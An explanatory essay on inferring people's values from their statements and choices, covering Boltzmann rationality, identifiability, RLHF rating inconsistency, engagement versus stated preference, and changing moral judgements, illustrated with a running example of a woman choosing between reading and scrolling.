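# Inferring human values from unreliable evidence: why statements and choices mislead, and what assumptions would identify true preferences

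## What would it mean to recover a person's values from imperfect evidence?

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Since at least the 1970s, economists have used records of people's choices to estimate what they care about and predict how they would respond to changes such as a new tax on cars. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the task later because they want machines to act on people's behalf, and nobody can write out in full what people want, even for a chore as small as scrambling an egg. Inferring what people want from evidence may avoid this problem. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

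In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields and find that researchers in each infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally, apart from disturbances that look random from outside. The importance of that assumption is clear when someone says one thing and does another. Suppose a woman named Dana says she wants to read in the evening, but she scrolls on her phone on 70% of evenings and reads on the other 30%.

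### Values, preferences, rewards and welfare

The phrase "what Dana wants" can mean several things. Her stated preference, the one she gives when asked, is for reading. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, given some assumption about how she chooses. On the simplest assumption, it is for scrolling. Behind either preference there may be a value, such as learning something or keeping up with friends. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes the common intuition that values are what people really care about, while preferences depend on their current understanding of the options. If Dana discovers that her novel is dull, she may lose her preference for reading but keep the value behind it.

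Dana's welfare is what is good for her, whether or not she prefers it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes welfare from revealed preference because people often prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future. He adds that deprived people may have learned to want little. One proposed remedy is to serve the preferences Dana would have if she were rational and informed. Gabriel points out that this means applying a corrective filter to her observed preferences, and somebody has to decide what the filter corrects. That decision is a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, or which preference counts as the true one, that cannot be learned by observing behaviour.

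A reward function, written R or r, represents what a person wants by giving a number to each situation and action. Dana's might give 1 to reading on a free evening and 0.4 to scrolling. The numbers are only as clear as the idea they stand for, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises researchers for switching between meanings. A "reward" may be how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that drives learning, or just a marker for a goal. "Preference" can likewise mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. These could all differ for Dana, who is disposed to scroll, may or may not enjoy it more, and judges that reading is better.

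The format also limits which values a reward function can express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a sum of rewards, each depending only on the present situation and action, cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise, because whether Dana is keeping one depends on what she said last week. Representing her values with a single number also requires that she can always trade one off against another, which philosophers who believe in incommensurable values deny.

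Alignment researchers rarely discuss these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that focus on value alignment. Two annotators read each one. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe "values", although 90% treat values as measurable and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Just over half treat values as static.

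These figures need some caution. The sample grew from papers on language assistants or training on human feedback, so it was likely to lean on preferences. The annotators also agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which gives a low kappa of 0.221 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Still, even if the 79% were fifteen points too high, most of the papers would lack a definition. Some researchers defend the omission. Burns and colleagues, quoted by Smart and colleagues, explicitly assume that the hard philosophical questions about values can wait. That may be reasonable for avoiding catastrophe, but it is less so for finding out whether Dana wants to read, because treating preferences as values assumes the answer.

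### Why a choice is a weak label

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Ordinary supervised learning needs many examples with correct labels. Weak supervision means learning from labels that are noisy, indirect or incomplete. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) sort these defects into inaccurate, inexact and incomplete supervision. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) describes an inexact label as one attached to the wrong proxy, meaning something near the thing of interest.

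Suppose the ideal label for Dana's evening were how much more she values reading than scrolling tonight. Nobody records that, but her phone does record her taps. A tap is inaccurate evidence if she picked up the phone to check the time and stayed for an hour. Even when she meant to scroll, the tap is inexact, because it shows which of the available options she chose but not what she valued in them. The record of taps is also incomplete, since it covers only the evenings she has actually had. Gabriel notes more generally that choices give reliable information only about situations people actually meet, so emergencies, where getting it right may matter most, leave almost no record. Dana's statement "I want to read" is a weak label too, because it doesn't indicate how much she wants to read or what she would give up for it, and she may say it partly because it sounds better.

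Weak labels can still be good enough to learn from. Wang and colleagues give the example of doctors estimating patients' risk of having a disease. Different doctors assign different probabilities to the same patient, but they find it easier to say how much more likely one patient is to have the disease than another, and these comparisons are less prone to bias. Wang and colleagues prove that these differences, together with the overall share of sick patients, are enough to estimate without bias how often a diagnostic rule errs. One can therefore train a rule without knowing whether any particular patient is sick.

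The proof works because it specifies exactly how the weak label relates to the true one, and it assumes that a true label exists. A patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test may show which doctor was right. No such test exists for Dana's evening, and philosophers and psychologists dispute whether people have true preferences of that sort. Even if they do, an observer still has to specify how the preference leads to the tap.

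### From values to behaviour and back

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put that relation in its simplest form. A person has a reward function R. A planner, p, is the process, with all its biases and limits, that turns the reward function into a policy. The policy, π, is a full description of what the person does, or how likely they are to do it, in every situation. So

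p(R) = π

and values go in at one end of the chain while behaviour comes out at the other. Dana's policy, for the only situation considered here, is to scroll with probability 0.7 and read with probability 0.3.

Someone who knew both R and p could calculate π, but an observer sees only π. Trying to infer a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It requires a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how a person's values produce their statements and choices. For choices, the human model consists of assumptions about the planner.

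Dana's reward function may rank scrolling above reading, with a planner that usually selects the higher-ranked option, or it may rank reading higher, with a planner that selects whatever is within reach. Both pairs produce 70% scrolling. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity is general and that preferring simple explanations does not remove it.

### Boltzmann rationality

The most common model of imperfect human choice in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they choose better options more often. The parameter β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers apply the same formula to statements by treating an answer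 to "which do you prefer?" as another noisy choice.

For Dana there are two options, so

P(scroll) / P(read) = exp(β × (value of scrolling − value of reading)).

Putting in her frequencies and taking logarithms gives

β × (value of scrolling − value of reading) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Her behaviour determines only this product, not its separate factors. If β is 10, scrolling is worth 0.085 more to her than reading. If β is 0.5, it is worth 1.69 more, a difference twenty times as large. So we can't tell from her choices whether she has a weak preference that she follows reliably or a strong one that she follows erratically.

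Part of this is only a choice of units. Multiplying all of Dana's values by ten and dividing β by ten describes the same person on a different scale. The size of the gap matters when someone has to compare it with something else. If Dana's flatmate wants the wifi off at nine, weighing his wish against hers requires putting both gaps on a common scale, and he and Dana may differ in β.

The sign of the product is a more serious problem. Since β is positive, a positive product means that scrolling is worth more to Dana than reading, and no choice of β will reverse that. Boltzmann rationality allows only for random slips, and someone who slips at random between two options still picks the better one at least half the time. The model therefore rules out in advance that Dana could be making a mistake on 70% of evenings, and implies that her mistakes are the evenings when she reads. If the pull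 of an immediate pleasure beats her better judgement on most of the evenings when she scrolls (economists call this present bias), then the human model is wrong, and so the inference is wrong too. Using a human model that does not match how people behave is called misspecification.

Economists often read the same formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always take the best option, and their behaviour looks random only because the researcher can't see everything they see. For example, Dana's phone may be out of battery on some evenings, or her book may have reached a good chapter. If these unseen factors follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, the choice probabilities are identical to Boltzmann's. On this reading, Dana makes no mistakes, and the formula still gives 0.85.

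### What more data would settle

Longer observation reduces some of the uncertainty about Dana, namely the part that comes from having too little data. Suppose an observer has watched her for ten evenings, and she scrolled on seven of them. A standard 95% interval then puts her long-run rate of scrolling between about 40% and 89%, and the product between about −0.4 and 2.1, so the observer can't be sure even which option she chooses more often. After a thousand evenings at the same rate, the interval for the product shrinks to roughly 0.71 to 0.98, provided her habits hold steady.

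Observing Dana's choices on a million evenings would fix the product of β and the size of the gap almost perfectly, but every way of dividing that product between the two would remain as plausible as before. A quantity is identifiable when, given the stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely. Under Boltzmann rationality, Dana's product is identifiable from her choices, but her β is not. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit even infinite data. Economists use "partially identified" for the same condition, in which the data narrow the answer to a set of possibilities but not to a single one.

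A set can still be informative, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how economists work with one. They first find all the answers that could have produced the observed data, then add assumptions a few at a time and report how much each shrinks the set. In Dana's case, the data alone allow any positive gap. Assuming that β lies between 0.5 and 2 narrows the gap to between 0.42 and 1.69, and assuming that β is exactly 1 narrows it to 0.85. The extra precision of the last answer comes entirely from the assumption.

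Skalse and colleagues treat the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in a given application. A system that only has to predict which option Dana will pick tomorrow meets this test. So does one that only has to rank her two options, provided it assumes Boltzmann rationality, because every reward function that fits the data then ranks scrolling above reading. If the planner is also uncertain, some of the reward functions that fit rank reading above scrolling, and the system can't determine whether to offer her the phone or hide it.

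### Where the problem arises in practice

Many AI systems in use depend on some version of this inference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward function fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. Typically, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the training procedure fits rewards that make the raters' choices likely, usually by Boltzmann's formula. If raters choose the more flattering of two answers 70% of the time, its fitted reward will be 0.85 higher than the other answer's (with β set to 1). The difference is the same whether the raters value flattery or are misled by it.

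Dana's case arises directly in recommender systems, which choose what to show people on a feed or in a shop. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many designers of these systems aim to show the items a user is most likely to engage with and presume that the user finds those items most rewarding. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. The problem is less serious in some other applications, such as route planning, because drivers presumably are not often tempted to take a road against their better judgment. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of drew on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

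Assistants that act for a user can't avoid the question as easily. Gabriel notes that systems working faster than people can supervise will have to make sound decisions by default, including in situations nobody gave instructions for. Suppose Dana's assistant controls her notifications, and a friend posts a video at nine o'clock. The assistant will hold the alert until morning if it goes by what she says, but let it through if it goes by what she does. Its designers have to choose a human model before it can learn anything about her values from either.

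## How reliable are people's statements and choices as evidence of their values?

Suppose Dana's assistant asks her how much she wants to read tonight, from 0 to 100, and she answers 80. An hour later it asks again in slightly different words, and she answers 55. She may have tapped the wrong part of the scale. The second question may have reminded her how tired she was. She may have had no view about tonight and made up a number both times. Or she may have taken the first question to be about reading in general and the second to be about the dull novel by her bed.

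The first two explanations fit a simple equation:

answer = preference + distortion + noise

Noise is random error that averages out over many answers, while distortion pushes answers the same way each time and so doesn't. The other two explanations don't fit the equation, because if Dana has no view, there is no preference to put in it, and if she reads the question differently, her answer reflects a preference about something else. Of the four explanations, Boltzmann rationality allows only for noise.

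### Noise and distortion

One way to detect these failures is to check whether people give the same answer to the same question twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two existing datasets of the kind developers use in RLHF. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find pairs of items that had nearly the same meaning and were scored by the same annotator. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

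By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on the choice of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper used the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs and found 55% inconsistent.

The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three of these asked for the same thing in different words, and on those three, annotators' two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the errors went in both directions and cancelled out, as random noise does. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Here the wording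 shifted scores mostly in one direction, so recruiting more annotators would not close the gap.

The best-known evidence of distortion comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option. Noise can't explain this difference, called a framing effect, because random slips would affect both groups alike. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

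Asking in a different way can also reverse the order of a person's preferences. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet might have a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but then named a higher price for selling the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random error alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or some other flaw in the experiments caused the reversals, but the reversals remained when they ran their own version with real money in 1979.

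Preference reversals matter for RLHF because some raters choose between two responses, while others score each response. If the two methods can produce opposite rankings of the same responses, the fitted reward function depends on the method as well as on what the rater wants.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse examined a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their party loyalty was much steadier than their views on any policy. Their answers were least steady on the roles of government and private business in areas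 such as housing and utilities.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews Converse's explanation of this and the dispute that followed. Converse doubted that people were really changing their minds, because the overall split of opinion barely moved and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. He proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If so, 13 in 20 people giving the same answer twice would mean that only 30% have an opinion. Those people always repeat their answer, and half of the other 70% repeat theirs by chance, which makes 65%.

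Converse tested this against a third interview. If the model was right, people who had switched sides between the first two interviews were all guessing, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The model fitted the answers to the housing question almost perfectly and those to the other questions fairly closely.

However, a different model can produce the same numbers. If everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it about 23% of the time, a person's two answers will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which again happens 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). If each question has only two possible answers, with opinion evenly split, both models predict the same results in the third interview. People who switched sides will repeat their second answer half the time, and people who did not switch will repeat theirs 73% of the time. Converse's questions allowed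 more than two answers, so his data contained more information, but other researchers still disagreed with him. Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and blamed the questions for most of the error. Robert Erikson rejected a literal reading of Converse's model.

Smith argues that opinions lie on a continuum from firm to absent, and he gives other evidence that people sometimes answer questions they have little opinion about. In a 1978 experiment, 4.7% of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but 22.4% did when the interviewer offered that answer as an option. In a Gallup poll from the same period, 96% of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25% did not know whether it was balanced.

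Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to AI training data. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which an annotator scored exactly the same reply from the same chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
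| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misread the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
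| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use it for training |

These shares call for some caution because the researchers sorted the cases by hand, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. For that reason they classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, so the link between small talk and non-attitudes is largely a result of their method. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of all ratings that have no preference behind them. None of the four cases about ethics or politics was classed as a non-attitude. This is mildly reassuring, since those ratings matter most for alignment, but four cases are too few to establish much.

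Constructed preferences are harder to deal with than non-attitudes. A person who rates the reply about Kanye West may reasonably see it as balanced one day and evasive another. Some researchers conclude that the person had no preference before being asked, but the ratings still give some information about which considerations the person takes seriously.

### Different readings of the question

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The two could disagree about every response even if both have firm preferences and apply them faithfully. Anyone who treats their ratings as answers to the same question will mistake their different readings of the word for different values. Asking each annotator again won't expose the problem, because each will give the same answer. Researchers have to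 interview annotators about what they thought the question meant, or check whether particular questions work differently in different groups.

Dana's case may involve the same confusion. When she says she wants to read in the evening, her assistant might count only books. If she also meant the long articles she opens on her phone, then on some evenings when she "scrolls" she is doing what she said she wanted to do.

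### Is consistency a fair test of a genuine preference?

If inconsistent answers often lack a preference behind them, one remedy is to remove the annotators who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of ratings in random sets of prompts

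where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme and come from the same annotator. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings are as scattered within a theme as they are across unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1. Their age, politics, education and other traits did almost nothing to predict their ratios, so a developer could not easily screen for consistency in advance.

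The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators also reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures are less clear than they look. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, though the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half moves the average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is harder to trace. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators at a time, in which 17 prompts flip if all five come from the more consistent half and 11 flip if all five come from the less consistent half. It gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell which comparison the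 18.6% describes. Still, the choice of annotators clearly affects which prompts a system learns to treat as harmful.

The ratio doesn't compare two answers to the same question, so a high ratio doesn't establish that an annotator lacks a preference and should be excluded. If one annotator gives five prompts about animal cruelty 90 each, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how graphic they are, the variances are 0 and 800. If both annotators have an average variance of 1,000 in random sets, their ratios are 0 and 0.8. The second annotator counts as much less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more closely. She also has the lower average, 60 against 90, so careful reading could account for some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

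Asking the same question twice is a better test, but it can't detect a consistent bias. A rater who always prefers the more flattering of two answers will pass every retest. Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. It may not even be necessary for a single pair of answers, since, as they also note, someone who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it.

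Dana's statements and choices could both be stable enough to pass the test, yet support different conclusions about what she wants. Whenever someone asks, she may say that she wants to read, but over the months she may scroll on a steady 70% of evenings.

### Comparing statements with choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares how informative people's statements and choices are, using an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Participants could look at their earlier choices while they wrote, and they had a reason to write well because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus.

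For each participant, the researchers set up two agents using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw the participant's 13 choices and the other saw the written instructions. The participants then chose from 13 new but similar pairs, and the researchers counted how many of these choices each agent had predicted.

The agent with the 13 choices predicted 74%, the agent with the instructions predicted 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65%. The difference between choices and instructions is statistically reliable but small, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two choices predicted as well as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs that often lead people to contradict themselves. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

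Ellis and Huang attribute the difference mainly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description of each participant from the 13 choices, an agent that saw only this description predicted 73% of the later choices. So a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, but people struggle to write one. The writer's skill matters even when the writer is an AI, since an agent using descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted only 71% of the later choices.

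The pairs that lead people to contradict themselves are based on a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change anyone's preference according to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one of four possible reversals of this or a closely related kind. This is not strong evidence of distortion, because the count includes reversals in either direction, and someone who answered by flipping coins would show at least one 94% of the time. For each additional reversal, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with the instructions and 2.6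 points lower for the agent with the choices. People whose choices are harder to reconcile may therefore also find them harder to describe.

Participants were poor judges of which method worked better for them. The agent based on their choices was better for 46% of participants and the one based on their instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Before learning any results, each participant picked one of the two agents to decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had picked the agent they believed would do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their beliefs about the agents.

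This experiment measures how well each kind of evidence predicts later choices, not how well it reveals values. In Dana's case, an agent that sees only her past behaviour and always predicts scrolling will be right on 70% of evenings, while an agent that takes her at her word and always predicts reading will be right on 30%. The first agent predicts better even if she really values reading. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or a wish to look good makes their statements differ from their choices.

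Good prediction also doesn't reveal why people choose as they do. Ellis and Huang also fitted an economic model in which people maximise expected utility but make Boltzmann-type errors, and it predicted 75% of later choices. A rival model, cumulative prospect theory, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, did about as well. The two models explain participants' choices differently, and comparing their accuracy could not show which explanation was right.

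### What people engage with and what they say they want

Scrolling through social media might tempt people to act against their better judgement, whereas choosing between lotteries probably doesn't tempt many. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 people who used Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering on them. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

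Overall, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Milli and colleagues did not measure how much participants engaged with the tweets, but Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed. Engagement and stated preference therefore seem to differ modestly on political tweets and to agree fairly well otherwise.

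The gap between users' statements and their choices does not show which is closer to what they value. Users may linger on quarrels they would rather not have seen, or they may enjoy the quarrels and not like to admit it. A later experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) fits the first explanation somewhat better. Researchers designed a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and participants saw less toxic content without enjoying the platform any less. If they had wanted the toxic posts, they would probably have enjoyed the platform less, although their reported enjoyment is itself a stated preference.

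Milli and colleagues also used stated preferences to build a feed for each participant, made up of the ten tweets the participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side of politics. It contained less hostility towards the participant's own side and about as much towards opponents. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them. Even so, a platform that switched from engagement to stated preferences might show people less anger but also fewer views they disagree with.

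## What if the values change while they are being observed?

Suppose Dana's assistant records her evenings for two months. She scrolls on 24 of 30 evenings (80%) in the first month and 18 of 30 (60%) in the second, which is still 70% overall. If the assistant applies Boltzmann's formula to each month separately, the product of β and the gap in value drops from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. At least five explanations fit this record, and they imply different things about what she wants.

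| Explanation | What may have happened in the second month | What changed | Best evidence of what she wants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing in particular | Nothing | Both months equally |
| Change of circumstances | Her friends were travelling and posted less | The options in front of her | Both months, each matched to its circumstances |
| Learning what she likes | She discovered that she enjoys crime novels | Her estimate of how rewarding reading is | Mainly the second month |
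| Change in values | She came to care more about learning things and less about keeping up with friends | Her reward function | The second month |
| Influence by the observer | The assistant began reminding her to read | Her circumstances, her estimates or her values | Depends on whether the influence was legitimate |

Noise is hard to rule out. If Dana's underlying rate is a steady 70%, two months will differ by six evenings or more about 12% of the time. Her choices may also have become noisier. If β fell from 1 in the first month to 0.29 in the second, perhaps because she was sleeping badly, her behaviour would change in the same way while the gap in value stayed at 1.39.

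Influence overlaps with the other explanations because it can cause change through any of them. A reminder may prompt Dana to pick up her book tonight, lead her to discover that she likes reading, or gradually change what she cares about.

The line between circumstances and values also depends on how the observer describes the situation. A tiring month at work is a change of circumstances if the description includes how tired Dana is, but it looks like a change in her reward function if the description leaves tiredness out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing methods mix moods, beliefs and biases into the rewards they infer, so the inferred rewards will change over time even if something deeper stays fixed.

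A third month of data would help a little. The best forecast for Dana's scrolling rate that month is 70% if the drop was noise, 80% if her friends come home and start posting again, and 60% if her values changed once and then settled. If the product keeps falling by 0.98 a month, the forecast is 36%. But a steady rate of 70% can easily produce an observed rate anywhere between 54% and 86% in a single month, so one more month could probably rule out only the 36% forecast. More data may never distinguish learning from a change in values, since both could produce the same choices from then on.

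### Repeated moral judgements

Researchers can hold circumstances roughly constant by asking people about the same imaginary case several times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked a relatively small group of participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, repeating cases in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial cases, but changed their answers on controversial ones 10–18% of the time according to the abstract, or 10–14% according to the paper's tables.

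Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of cases. But when they used answers generated by a consistent rule, the models still agreed on only 88%, presumably because one session contains too few answers to determine the rule exactly. So 12 of the roughly 20 percentage points of disagreement could have arisen even if everyone had answered consistently.

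Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of this study over three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to these pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of their answers to the same pair will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

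People changed their answers more often on pairs they found harder, and Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise. This is weak evidence, because Boltzmann rationality, which treats errors as random, predicts the same pattern. A person picks the worse option about 5% of the time if the product of β and the gap in value between the options is 3, but 38% of the time if it is 0.5. The 6–20% figure also includes answers that changed within a single session, so it does not measure change over days.

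A better test is whether answers drift further apart over time, since steady noise alone would make answers given a week apart differ no more than answers given two days apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and found that agreement between two models of the same person fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). Something besides steady noise therefore probably affected the answers of at least some participants.

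These changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models with the 147 who were more stable in both. A neural network trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When the researchers instead trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. These differences don't show that values changed, since someone who answers erratically is hard to predict even if their values stay the same.

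Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. Errors rose significantly with the number of cases since training when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the rise was not quite significant for the second (p = 0.06). A regression in the paper's appendix implies that a network trained on an unstable participant's first session would get about 27% of answers wrong after 10 further cases and 31% after 240 (assuming the regression uses a natural logarithm). For stable participants, the error rate would rise from about 15% to 17%. Most of the error was therefore present almost from the start, and drift added only a few percentage points. However, participants who finished all five sessions took only about eight days on average, and their values might change more over a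 year.

Keswani and colleagues also found that participants who gave stable answers came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, since attending to one feature is less work than weighing eight. In that case, a system meant to follow people's considered judgements should give their later answers less weight. But participants may instead have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell which happened from choices alone and would need to ask people for their reasons.

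### Watching someone who is still learning

One way to make progress is to assume that only one of the five explanations applies. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that a person has a fixed reward function but is still discovering it. The person tries an option, experiences its reward and chooses again. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and tries to infer the reward function.

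How much the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. A weak assumption is that the person has vanishing average regret. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option:

regret after T evenings = sum over the evenings of (value of the best option − value of the option chosen)

If reading is worth 1 to Dana and scrolling 0.4, each evening of scrolling adds 0.6 to her regret. Her 42 evenings of scrolling out of 60 give a total regret of 25.2, or an average of 0.42 per evening. Under the assumption of vanishing average regret, this average approaches zero as the number of evenings grows, so she must eventually read on almost every evening. Two months of mostly scrolling don't contradict the assumption, because it concerns only the long run.

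Under this assumption, the observer can learn Dana's best option by guessing each evening that it is whatever she chose the evening before. From the second evening on, the observer's loss equals Dana's loss from the previous evening. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most Dana's total regret plus 1, because the observer has no earlier choice to copy on the first evening and can lose up to 1. Since Dana's average regret approaches zero, so does the observer's average loss.

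But the observer can't learn the rest of her reward function, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove with a counterexample. Suppose Dana reads every evening. She has no regret if reading is worth 1 and scrolling 0, or if both are worth 0.5, because then neither choice is better. Her behaviour is identical in the two cases, so the observer has to make the same guess in both. The two reward functions are √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. That error recurs every evening and does not shrink however long the observer watches.

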